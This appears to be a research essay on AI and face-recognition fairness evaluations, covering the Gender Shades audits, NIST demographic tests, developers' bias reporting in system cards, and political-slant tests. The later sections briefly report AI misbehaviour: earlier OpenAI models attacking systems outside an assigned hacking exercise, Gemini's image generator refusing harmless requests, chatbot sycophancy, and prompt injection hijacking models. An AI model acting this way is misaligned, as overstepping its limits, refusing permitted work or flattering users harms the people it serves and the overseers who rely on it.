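University grants take a long time to produce a test. Researchers who applied to the fairness programme in June 2019 heard back in 2020, and those who applied in August 2021 heard back in 2022. Those who won grants then had to hire people, collect data and publish. A three-year project funded in 2022 would produce its final results in 2025, when the White House was asking for political neutrality. NSF hoped that companies could apply results quickly if researchers worked with them and used real-world data and systems from the start.

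Other funders move faster. The philanthropic adviser Founders Pledge describes a $200,000 grant to Apart Research, a non-profit, for a six-month task force on tests of manipulation. The European Union's AI Office needed the tests before its enforcement powers took effect in August. Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that signatories of the EU code must assess, so in this case officials named the risk before a donor paid for a way to measure it. NSF and DARPA, the US military's research agency, have also planned grants of roughly $750,000 to $3 million each, lasting up to a year, for work on AI reliability, according to Granted AI, a company that advises grant applicants.

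These delays make it harder to compare political events with published tests. An academic test of demographic bias that appeared in 2024 may have begun with money from 2020, so its publication is weak evidence about the politics of 2024. Cancellations take effect sooner because they stop work already under way, but much of the loss will be tests that researchers would have finished in 2027 or later.

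## What happened when companies were publicly named

In February 2018, two researchers published error rates for software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. By August, all three companies had released versions that made far fewer mistakes about darker-skinned women. This is the clearest before-and-after evidence that public criticism can lead companies to fix a fault. But the follow-up study covers only five companies, and large gaps between groups remain in software that recognises individuals, which is a different task.

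### The 2018 audit

Standard test sets at the time contained so few darker-skinned women that overall results hid the errors systems made on them. Darker-skinned women were only 4.4 percent of the people in a set that NIST released in 2015.

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) built a more balanced set of faces from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. They picked these countries because their parliaments had many women and skin tones differ widely between the African and European countries. A dermatologist rated each face on the six-type Fitzpatrick skin scale, and the researchers grouped the three palest types as lighter and the other three as darker. They sorted people into women and men because the software gave only those two answers. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 percent of the set, or about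 270 people.

"Gender Shades" chose Microsoft and IBM for their large market share. It added Megvii, which sells its software as Face++, because earlier research had found that Western and Asian face recognition systems tended to work better on faces from their own region. The table gives the percentage of faces each product got wrong in April and May 2017.

| Company | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
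| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Megvii | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

The African portraits were often of lower quality than the European ones, which could have produced the gap in error rates. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were sharp and consistently lit and showed people with a wide range of skin types. Error rates for darker-skinned women were about as high there, from 23.8 percent for Microsoft to 36.0 percent for Megvii, so picture quality can't explain most of the gap. Skin colour may not fully explain it either, because the software may have learned from too few faces with certain shapes, or from too few women with certain hairstyles or clothing.

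The researchers told the companies about their results before publishing them, much as security experts do with software flaws. On 19 December 2017 they sent all three companies a copy of the paper with the company names removed. The New York Times reported the results on 9 February 2018, and Buolamwini and Gebru presented them at a conference on 24 February with the companies named. Naming several competitors at once put extra pressure on each, because a company that did nothing would look worse if its rivals improved.

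### The second audit

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test on 21 August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not covered. They added Amazon after learning that police were using its face recognition software, and Kairos, a much smaller company, because it had responded publicly to the first audit. The table shows the percentage of darker-skinned women each product misclassified.

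| Company | Named in the first audit | May 2017 | August 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7 | 17.0 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 |

The named companies cut their products' error for this group by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The first audit had presented the fault as demographic bias, but fixing it also reduced overall error by 5.7 to 8.3 points.

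IBM's software improved a lot between the two audits, but a large disparity remained. In 2017 it got about 154 of the 1,270 portraits wrong, and about 94 of those showed darker-skinned women. In 2018 it got about 56 wrong, and about 46 of those showed darker-skinned women. The counts are approximate partly because the second audit left out portraits in which the software found no face. IBM had halved its mistakes about darker-skinned women, but their share of all its mistakes rose from about three-fifths to four-fifths. The gap in error rates between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men narrowed from 34.4 to 16.7 percentage points.

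IBM reported a much better result from its own version of the test, in which the new software got only 3.46 percent of darker-skinned women wrong. IBM counted only the answers the software gave with at least 99 percent confidence, whereas the outside researchers counted every answer. Leaving out the hard cases makes a product look more accurate, and whether that is fair depends on whether customers also discard its less confident answers.

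Amazon made a similar argument after the ACLU tested the company's face recognition software on members of Congress. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026), Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80 percent instead of the 99 percent it recommended for police work. The ACLU replied that a product that is inaccurate at its default setting is dangerous. Some companies respond to an audit by attacking it. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), Buolamwini told a House committee that she had met "corporate hostility" after publishing evidence of bias in a product.

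### Did publicity cause the repairs?

IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their new versions and stressed the importance of training data. Microsoft also said it had changed how it tested the software. These statements are better evidence of the audit's influence than timing alone, because neither company had to credit its critics. But public statements don't reliably show how much a company fixed. Megvii said little about the audit, at least in English, and reduced its errors the most. Kairos's founder wrote publicly about the problem and his personal connection to it as a minority founder, yet the company's software still misclassified more than a fifth of darker-skinned women.

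IBM released its new version 66 days after the researchers' December notice, just before the conference, so it must have done most of its work before the newspaper story appeared. It may have acted because it knew the story was coming, or it may already have been working on an update, since 66 days is not long to collect data, retrain a model and test it. Microsoft and Megvii took about six months and released their new versions a day apart.

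The software was probably improving anyway. The Federation of American Scientists notes that errors in NIST's face recognition tests have roughly halved every two years for decades. If sex classification improved at the same pace, error rates would have fallen by about 35 percent in the 15 months between the audits. IBM's rate for darker-skinned women would have dropped from 34.7 to about 22.5 percent without any publicity; it fell to 17.0. Microsoft's would have dropped to about 13.5 percent and Megvii's to about 22.4, but they fell to 1.5 and 4.1. Ordinary progress could account for most of IBM's improvement but much less of the other two companies'. The comparison is rough because the trend comes from a different task.

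Amazon and Kairos are the unaudited comparison companies, but nobody had measured their software in 2017, so we don't know how much it improved. Amazon's error rate might have started at 50 percent and fallen by almost 19 points, about as much as Microsoft's. Both companies did better in August 2018 than IBM and Megvii had done in May 2017, so even if they hadn't improved, their error rates were not uniquely high. Amazon was also under public pressure, because critics were attacking its sales to police. Amazon's results alone can't establish that companies fix the number critics publish and neglect the rest, though that may be true.

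Five companies are also too few to rule out luck. If being named made no difference, and any three of the five were equally likely to have the lowest error rates in 2018, the three named companies would rank best one time in ten, since there are ten ways to choose three companies from five. Even the most favourable ranking would therefore miss the usual 5 percent standard for statistical significance. The researchers also didn't choose the companies at random, and Microsoft and IBM had more money to spend on repairs than Kairos did.

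The second audit used the same portraits as the first. The researchers had not given the set to any company, but the photographs were on public websites, and the first paper contained enough information to rebuild the set. IBM had tested its own software on a similar set. A company could have tuned its software to do well on official portraits without improving it as much on ordinary photographs. Buolamwini also worked on both audits. An audit by a different team, using different people's faces, would have provided stronger evidence.

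Publicity probably sped up the repairs at Microsoft and Megvii, whose products improved much more than the general trend would predict. Customer demand is a weaker explanation for the timing, because standard test sets did not reveal the fault to customers, and none of the three companies' documentation reported results on existing tests of sex classification. The companies evidently could fix much of the problem within months, so their earlier neglect was more a matter of priorities than of ability. NIST's 2015 report that such software was less accurate for women had not been enough to change those priorities. Two years later, the three products still had error rates 8 to 21 percentage points higher for women than for men.

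One repair created a new problem when IBM built a more diverse collection of faces from photographs on the photo-sharing site Flickr without the consent of the people in them. A test that counts errors by skin type and sex gives a company no reason to ask for consent.

### Recognising a face is a different task

Gender Shades tested software that classifies sex, although people often cite it as proof that face recognition is biased. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a NIST report by Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), explains the difference. Software that classifies sex looks at one photograph and picks from categories that its developers built in. Recognition software, which has no built-in category for each person, turns two faces into lists of numbers and calculates how similar the lists are. If the score reaches a threshold, the software treats the two photographs as showing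 the same person.

Recognition software can make two kinds of mistake. It can match photographs of two different people (a false positive), which can lead police to the wrong suspect, or fail to match two photographs of the same person (a false negative), which can lock people out of their own phones. A company can retrain its sex classifier without changing either error rate in its recognition software.

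The NIST researchers cited the audits of sex classification, earlier studies of recognition, and a Georgetown University report among their reasons for checking whether recognition software had a similar problem. The audits were not the only influence, but this is good evidence that publicity about one fault led a government agency to measure a related one.

Researchers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 mostly commercial face recognition algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs from police, visa, immigration and border records. False negative rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three, while false positive rates often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In the higher-quality photographs, false positive rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans.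 Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matters. A few of the most accurate algorithms for searching a database had no detectable difference in false positives between groups.

NIST has continued these tests. Its *FRTE Demographics* page, last updated on 5 March 2025, compares algorithms, each with a threshold that allows 3 false positives per 100,000 comparisons overall. The Federation of American Scientists used these results to calculate that the ten best systems had, on average, about 23 times as many false positives for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans. The rate was also about 4.6 times higher for women than for men. For the top system, the rate ranged from about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 to about one in 50 for West African women over 65.

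The most extreme ratios are uncertain because the smallest groups provide less data and some records may have the wrong name. NIST also uses country of birth as a proxy for race. Brendan Klare, chief scientist at a face recognition company, told the Federation that in practice his company sees only about a 1.5-fold difference between racial groups. He knows how customers use the software, but his company benefits from a low figure.

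The ratio between two groups' error rates can stay the same while both groups benefit. If false positives fall from 60 to 20 per million for one group and from 6 to 2 for another, the first group's rate is still ten times higher, but the gap has shrunk from 54 to 18 per million. Recognition software has partly followed this pattern. On one of NIST's tests, the error rate fell by two-thirds between 2020 and 2025. Some companies also reduced the ratio between groups within two or three years of their first evaluation, while at others it stayed the same or grew. Publishing every company's results therefore didn't lead every company to fix the difference, although Klare said NIST's tests had helped his company find and reduce some of it.

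Large differences between groups remained in 2026. Grother's June talk, *Face Recognition* (2026), gave false positive rates in database searches of 1 in 16 for East Asian women and about 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men. But differences were falling among the newest algorithms for estimating age, according to May 2026 results described in Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. Age estimation is closer to the task in Gender Shades because it also analyses a single face.

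Companies have a commercial reason to care about these tests. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) advertised its top performance in NIST's latest test of searching a database for a face. A vendor competing on overall accuracy may also reduce the difference in accuracy between groups, but it can rise in the ranking without doing so.

### Leaving the market

During mass protests against racism in the United States in June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each restricted sales of face recognition software instead of announcing another fix. IBM left the market and shut down access to its software. Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year. Microsoft said it would not let police use its software until Congress passed a law regulating the technology.

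These decisions did not follow the audit results. Microsoft had almost closed the gap on the parliament portraits, IBM had halved its gap, and Amazon had the worst result in the second audit, yet all three acted in the same month. The protests explain this better than any new measurement does. The earlier audits may have contributed, since civil rights groups, Amazon shareholders and then-Senator Kamala Harris had cited Gender Shades in letters about face recognition. Withdrawing from police work also addressed the objection to surveillance, which more accurate software could not have done.

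Police could still buy from other companies. Clearview AI, which has collected billions of face images from the internet, is now one of the suppliers US police use most. By March 2026, the United States had at least nine documented wrongful arrests, mostly of Black people, after false facial recognition matches, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Better software would not have prevented all of them, because in several cases officers relied on blurred images or ignored evidence that they had the wrong person.

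IBM's withdrawal also made it harder to find out whether its repair had lasted. Both audits relied on access that IBM sold to any developer. Once IBM ended that access, outsiders could no longer run a third test on the software that had improved least.

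## What developers' published evaluations cover

Developers publish less about demographic bias when they release a model than they did in 2022 and 2023, and at least one person inside a company blames the political climate. But this reporting hit its recent low in the third quarter of 2024, before the US presidential election, and partly recovered in 2025 under a president who opposed such work. In 2026, two leading developers differed in what they covered. In June, Anthropic reported on stereotypes, political slant and election integrity in neighbouring sections of one system card. In September, OpenAI gave factual errors their own section but had none for those three topics.

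### Developers and outsiders

Reuel and colleagues collected the reports that more than 50 developers published with 186 model releases between 2018 and September 2025. They scored each report on seven kinds of social impact:

- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- unequal performance for different groups
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

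A report got 0 if it contained nothing about the topic and 1 for a vague statement that the company checks for the problem. It got 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for a result with enough detail about the method to interpret it. A report that gave only a BBQ score would get a 2 for bias.

Developers' own evaluations averaged 0.77, while outside evaluations averaged 2.64. These averages hardly changed from an earlier version of the study (0.72 and 2.62), although the researchers enlarged their sample of evaluations published after release to 248 sources for the 2026 version. Outsiders produced 211 of these sources, developers produced 17, and developers who tested rivals' models along with their own produced the other 20. Some of the "outside" results therefore come from competitors.

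The researchers also fitted a statistical model that controls for the year, the type of organisation and whether the developer released the model's weights. For bias, the odds of a developer's evaluation reaching any given level of detail were about one thirty-eighth of the odds for an outsider's (log-odds ratio −3.64).

These comparisons make developers' reports look vaguer than they are. Reuel and colleagues gave a developer's report a 0 for every topic it left out, but they found outside evaluations by searching for each topic by name, so an outside paper on energy use lost no points for ignoring stereotypes. They also kept only outside papers that had passed peer review, and reviewers expect a description of the method.

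Of the 186 release reports, 125 did not mention bias. The other 61 average about 2.1, based on the quarterly scores, so developers who write about bias at all often give a concrete result. Most of the gap comes from companies that publish nothing on the subject.

Sixteen volunteers did the scoring. When a second person rescored 390 items, the two scores matched exactly in 85 percent of cases and differed by no more than one point in 96 percent, which is good agreement. But the scores measure only how fully a developer describes a test, so a badly designed test with a thorough description gets a 3.

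### When reporting on bias fell

The table gives the average scores for bias and sensitive content in reports published at release.

| Quarter | Releases | Bias | Sensitive content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023, first | 4 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 2023, second | 11 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 2023, third | 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2023, fourth | 11 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 2024, first | 18 | 0.94 | 1.11 |
| 2024, second | 15 | 0.87 | 1.33 |
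| 2024, third | 22 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 2024, fourth | 19 | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| 2025, first | 14 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| 2025, second | 22 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| 2025, third | 11 | 1.09 | 1.36 |

The bias score dropped from 0.87 to 0.23 between the second and third quarters of 2024, before the presidential election that November, so the change of president is unlikely to have caused it. The 22 reports from the third quarter earned about 5 points for bias in total, so at least 17 contained nothing on the subject. The average score then rose from 0.32 in the second half of 2024 to 0.57 in the first nine months of 2025. In the third quarter of 2025, when President Trump signed the order against "woke AI", the score reached 1.09, its highest since early 2023.

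Some companies may have become cautious before the election, since right-leaning outlets were already complaining about "woke" chatbots. But those companies had more reason to be cautious in 2025, when the White House took up the complaint.

The quarterly scores are also noisy. The 1.5 from early 2023 is based on four reports, and a fifth with full marks would have raised it to 1.8. Four reports with full marks and seven with zero would produce the 1.09.

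The mix of developers also changed each quarter. Google averaged 2.0 for bias over 15 releases, while the Chinese company Alibaba scored 0 on all 10 of its releases. If one quarter had ten reports like Google's and ten like Alibaba's, and the next had four and sixteen, the average would fall from 1.0 to 0.4 even if neither company had changed its practice. American developers as a group averaged 1.09 for bias and Chinese developers 0.25, so a run of Chinese releases would lower the average regardless of US politics.

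Sensitive content is a useful comparison because companies have clear commercial reasons to test for it. Its score mostly moves with the bias score. Both were high in early 2023, dropped in the third quarter of 2024 and jumped in the third quarter of 2025. A different set of companies, or thinner reports in general, would explain why reporting on hate speech fell and recovered at the same times as reporting on bias, but a political reaction against work on bias would not.

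Adding up the quarters removes some of the noise. These yearly averages weight each quarter by its number of releases.

| Topic | 2022 (17 releases) | 2023 (38) | 2024 (74) | 2025 to September (47) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bias | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Unequal performance | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Sensitive content | 1.12 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Environmental costs | 1.71 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.23 |

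From 2023 to 2025, the bias score fell by about a third and the sensitive content score by about an eighth. Coverage of bias therefore probably fell by more than the general decline in reporting explains. But the score for unequal performance, which is also a form of demographic bias, rose slightly. Tests for unequal performance often compare languages, and a company that sells abroad wants its model to work in all of them. Alibaba scored 1.4 for unequal performance and 0 for bias.

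Environmental reporting fell most, with the largest drop between 2022 and 2023, under President Biden. A report could earn a point for it just by listing the hardware and running time used in training, and companies may have stopped publishing those details to keep them from competitors.

Comparing each company with its own past avoids distortion from changes in which companies are sampled. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early models, up to Llama 2 in 2023, but mentioned it only vaguely for its latest release in the sample. Reuel and colleagues found similar declines at Google and Anthropic. These declines are the best evidence that companies became less forthcoming, though they don't explain why.

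The sample also ends too early to show the effect of OMB's purchasing rules.

### Reasons from people who build and test models

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people in September and October 2025. Five worked for companies, two for non-profits, two at universities and one for a civil society organisation. One interviewee, who worked on model design at an American company, called bias "not a priority right now" and said that in the current climate it is "something we downplay". The second remark is the only direct evidence of political influence.

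The bias score had just reached its highest level in more than two years, so the remark can't be true of the whole industry at that moment, though it may well be true of one company.

The same person said that evaluations often depend on product adoption, business metrics or regulation, so the study's clearest statements about politics and about customer demand come from one person. The two motives are compatible, because a company that sees no commercial value in publishing a bias score loses little by leaving it out when the subject becomes politically awkward.

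The interview results call for some caution because the researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and referrals, and showed them charts of the reporting trends before asking what had caused the trends. People shown a chart of a decline will usually come up with an explanation, whether or not they know the cause.

Reputation came up several times, and concern about it can lead companies to test more but publish less. It leads them to test heavily for toxic output. On energy use, however, a participant from a Canadian company said that the environment had become "a touchy subject", so companies avoided looking bad by reporting nothing.

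Reputational concerns are hard to separate from political ones. In an article on the Trump administration's purchasing rules, Fortune (2025) described complaints about bias as a potential high-profile business risk for OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

One participant said companies also run evaluations to comply with rules and reduce their exposure to risk. But few rules in 2025 required developers of general-purpose models to publish anything about demographic bias, so a company that acts only when a regulator forces it to had little reason to report on it.

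Several participants said that social impacts are hard to measure. One academic said that bias depends heavily on context and that "there are no evals" for it. A participant from a company in France said that designing new methods takes a lot of time, and one from a non-profit lacked the staff. Difficulty can explain why a topic never got much coverage, but it explains a decline less well, because the older tests did not become harder to run. Outsiders also managed to test for bias, and the researchers found 465 of their results, counting each model separately.

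### Missing tests in 2024

The complaint about missing methods had some basis. In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations of generative AI. The reviewers, all from Google DeepMind, found three gaps.

Few published evaluations covered any output other than text, so a developer could more easily count false sentences about the fictional candidate Dana Reyes than test how readily a model would make a fake photograph of her in handcuffs.

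Several ethical and social risks also had no evaluation, so a developer would have had to invent a test before reporting on one of them. This limits what readers can infer from a missing result in a card of that period.

The third gap was that most evaluations covered the model but not the setting in which people use it. A test can measure how often a model invents a criminal conviction, but not whether voters see the claim, believe it or pass it on. A misinformation benchmark score may therefore reveal little about what worries an election official.

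The review describes the tests available by October 2024, and developers have since filled some of the gaps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes safety tests that combine images with text and tests that use long conversations with simulated users about mental health and self-harm. Simulated users make a test more realistic, but they don't show what happens to actual people afterwards.

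### Bias, slant, misinformation and error in system cards

Reuel and colleagues scored seven topics, none of which is political slant, misinformation or factual error. Their bias category centres on stereotypes and harm to marginalised groups. If a company replaced a stereotype test with a test of political slant, it could lose points in the bias category and gain none elsewhere. Its scores would then show a decline, even though the company had only changed what it tested for.

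The next table therefore sorts what five developers have reported under the four descriptions of failure. A card covers a topic if it has a section on it or gives a result; a passing remark doesn't count. For the 2026 cards, the coding includes the sections on how the model behaves but excludes appendices and the sections on catastrophic risks, such as weapons. The demographic bias entries for Google, Meta and xAI follow Reuel and colleagues' scores, which run to September 2025. The entry for xAI on political slant follows Hickok's review of its cards. A dash marks a topic outside this coding and doesn't mean the company ignored it.

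| Developer | Demographic bias | Political slant | Misinformation or persuasion | Factual error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Yes in July 2026, no in September 2026 | No in September 2026 | No in September 2026 | Yes in September 2026 |
| Anthropic | Yes in June 2026 | Yes in June 2026 | Yes in June 2026 | No section under "bias and integrity" in June 2026 |
| Google | Yes in at least 8 of 15 releases | – | – | – |
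| Meta | Yes for Llama 2 in 2023, vague by 2025 | – | – | – |
| xAI | No in three releases | Acknowledged in one card, no mention of bias in Grok 4.1's | – | – |

The figure for Google is a minimum. Google needed 30 points to average 2.0 over 15 releases. Reports without a concrete result could earn at most 1 point each, so at least eight reports must have included one.

The table is too sparse to establish a trend across the industry. It covers political slant for only three developers and factual error for two, and it has no 2026 entries for Google, Meta or xAI. It is more useful for checking particular claims, such as that companies have replaced tests of demographic bias with tests of political slant. Anthropic had not done so by June 2026, when its card gave about two pages each to political even-handedness, the BBQ test of demographic bias, and election integrity. A separate section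 on misuse covered influence campaigns run by AI agents.

OpenAI's cards don't fit the idea either. The July 2026 card for GPT-5.6 has a bias section that fits on one page and contains a single test. It measures what OpenAI calls first-person fairness, meaning whether a chatbot treats its own users differently according to who they seem to be. The GPT-6 Astra card, published two months later, has no section on bias or political slant among its first nine.

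The federal purchasing rules were in force by then. If they were shaping what OpenAI put in its cards, September 2026 would have been a natural time to add a section on slant. OpenAI may have given such results directly to agencies, since the rules don't require vendors to publish them.

OpenAI may have dropped the fairness section for technical reasons, but it gave none in the card. It did explain there that it had retired two older tests of prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or file hijack a model, because recent models had saturated them.

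Other subjects took up far more room. OpenAI devoted about 50 pages of the GPT-6 Astra card to whether the model respects limits on its actions and whether people can monitor its reasoning. One of the new tests followed an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which earlier OpenAI models misbehaved while working on difficult hacking exercises. The test checks whether a model stuck on such an exercise will attack a system outside its assignment. OpenAI connected the test with the incident, which is stronger evidence of what prompted the test than anything its cards offer on bias. But OpenAI had to deal with the security failure itself, so it would have had reason to build the test even without political interest.

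Factual error has remained more consistently a part of published evaluations. In the August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI listed fewer hallucinations among the model's main advances. A year later, it was testing GPT-6 Astra on conversations that users had flagged for factual mistakes. This continued attention is easier to attribute to customer demand than to politics.

Even a complete table of this kind gives a one-page section the same "yes" as a fifty-page one. Cards also change after publication. OpenAI updated the GPT-6 Astra card on three dates in its first month. Companies publish some results elsewhere, too. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, announced their 2025 slant tests in posts on their websites, which someone who read only system cards could miss.

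Other results come out late. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without a report, and its fairness results appeared a year and a half later, according to Reuel and colleagues. By then, customers had chosen the model without seeing those results.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, assesses catastrophic risks near the front, whereas the September card did so in section 10. The risks it tracks are biological and chemical weapons, cyber-attacks and AI that improves itself. As with the EU code, concern about these dangers may have lowered the priority of bias without any argument over whether chatbots lean left.

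## Case history: from demographic bias to political slant

Before 2024, developers who reported on "bias" mostly meant stereotypes or worse performance for some groups. By the end of 2025, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all used the word for political slant and published results on it. This work began before President Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI", though the order probably made companies keener to publicise it. Academics had measured slant in 2023, and Anthropic had reported on it five months before the order. Slant tests generally haven't replaced the older ones, and only Meta's announcement of Llama 4 seems to substitute one for the other.

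### Google's image generator

In early February 2024, Google added a feature to its Gemini chatbot that generated images of people. Users soon posted its images of Black Founding Fathers, a female pope and a dark-skinned soldier from Nazi-era Germany. Gemini also often failed to generate images of white people when asked. Google paused the feature within three weeks.

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the generator to show a range of people, so that a request for football players, for instance, wouldn't produce only one ethnicity. But Google hadn't allowed for requests where a range makes no sense, and the model had also become so cautious that it refused harmless requests. This failure grew out of an attempt to repair demographic bias, since researchers had criticised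 earlier image generators for depicting most doctors as men.

Raghavan called the pictures inaccurate and mentioned hallucinations, which framed the fault as a reliability problem. Conservative commentators accused Google of bias against white people, which is still a complaint about demographic bias. They also blamed a "woke" agenda at technology companies, which is a political complaint. According to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, the episode first drew public attention to political bias in generative AI. Once critics attributed unequal treatment of races to a company's politics, "bias" could refer to the unequal treatment or to the politics.

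Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff on 27 February that some answers had "shown bias" and promised "robust evals and red-teaming", according to Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024). That promise fits any of these descriptions. Google also seems to have fixed at least one written answer. Elon Musk had shared a Gemini reply that didn't specify whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm, and Gemini later answered the question by describing the millions of deaths Stalin caused. An outsider couldn't tell from this whether Google had changed the model's general behaviour or only its response to a famous question.

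### Meta's claims for Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025. The bias section of Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reports results only on political and social topics. Meta wrote that all leading models "historically have leaned left" on these topics because of the training data available on the internet. Llama 4 refused fewer than 2 percent of questions on debated topics, down from 7 percent for Llama 3.3. It gave answers with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3 and about as often as xAI's Grok.

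Meta didn't include the questions or define a strong lean. It also didn't give the underlying rates, so "half as often" could mean a drop from 40 percent to 20 or from 2 percent to 1. 404 Media's *Facebook pushes its Llama 4 AI model to the right* contrasts Meta's use of "bias" with a large body of research on discrimination by race, gender and nationality. For its models up to Llama 2, Meta had reported on demographic bias in detail.

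Critics questioned both Meta's motive and its facts. Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute called the change a "blatant ideological play" for the Trump administration's favour, according to Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025), but Hanna cited no inside knowledge of Meta's decision. The factual objection has stronger evidence. In 2023, researchers at three universities found that, of the models they tested, Llama gave the most right-wing authoritarian answers and ChatGPT gave the most left-leaning ones. Later versions of Llama may have moved left, but the finding contradicts Meta's statement that all leading models have historically leaned left.

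### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI published its slant test on 9 October 2025. Its staff picked about 100 topics from US party platforms and from cultural disputes, such as those over parenting and gender roles. They wrote five questions on each topic, worded as charged liberal, mildly liberal, neutral, mildly conservative and charged conservative. For border policy, the charged liberal question asks why the country funds "racist border militarization" while children die, and the charged conservative one asks why the military isn't stopping an invasion. An ideal model could match the user's tone but would keep its facts, reasoning and coverage the same for all five.

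An automated grader, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, checks each response for five faults, which OpenAI calls axes:

- dismissing the user's view, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes
- amplifying the political stance in the question
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one of several legitimate viewpoints when the user didn't ask for just one
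- refusing a political question without a valid reason

The grader combines these into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. OpenAI's staff also wrote reference answers as examples of objective responses. Even those answers scored above 0, so no model should be expected to score 0.

OpenAI reports what it calls worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, two of its older models, and says that GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30 percent. A cut of that size would lower the scores to about 0.097 and 0.075. These scores don't show how many answers were biased, because many slightly biased answers and a few seriously biased ones can produce the same average. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias, and charged questions produced a moderate amount. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones.

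OpenAI also graded a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 1 in 10,000 responses showed signs of political bias. Most people use ChatGPT for things other than politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If 1 response in 100 concerned politics, an overall rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean that 1 in 100 political responses showed signs of bias.

*OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* argues that much of this is really sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. People who rate answers during training tend to prefer those that match their own politics, so a model learns to agree. This criticism fits the second fault on the list better than the third or fourth, because a model that echoes every user has no fixed slant but could still reinforce each user's views.

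The test also excludes answers that rely on web search, so it would miss a chatbot that wrote in a neutral tone but took its information mostly from one side's newspapers.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

OpenAI grades answers one at a time, whereas Anthropic compares them in pairs. Anthropic's test, published on 13 November 2025, has 1,350 pairs of prompts that make the same kind of request from opposing political sides. The pairs cover 150 topics and nine types of task, including essays, stories, jokes and analysis.

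Suppose one prompt asks a model for an essay arguing that Democratic health care policies are better, and another asks for the same essay for Republican policies. The model writes three detailed paragraphs for the Democrats, conceding that their plan would cost more. It writes a few bullet points for the Republicans and concedes nothing. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then grades the pair of responses on three measures.

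| Measure | What the grader looks for | This pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Even-handedness | Similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence | Low score, because one side got an essay and the other got bullet points |
| Opposing perspectives | Caveats or counterarguments within an answer | Present in one answer out of two |
| Refusals | The model declines the request | None |

Even-handedness is the main measure. The second measure checks for caveats, which someone who requests a persuasive essay may not want. OpenAI's test makes an exception for users who ask for only one side.

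Anthropic ran the test on two of its own models and four from rivals. The table gives the results in percent. A high score is better for the first measure, and a low one is better for refusals.

| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97 | Below 31 | Below 9 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96 | 34 | Near 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95 | 46 | 5 |
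| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94 | 35 | 3 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89 | Below 31 | Below 9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66 | 31 | 9 |

Anthropic treats the top four as roughly equal. Part of GPT-5's lower score may come from the set-up. Claude ran with its chatbot's usual system prompt, which includes instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Llama 4's refusal rate was 9 percent, far above the figure of under 2 percent that Meta had published. The companies used different questions, so both figures could be right, but comparing percentages from different developers would mislead a buyer.

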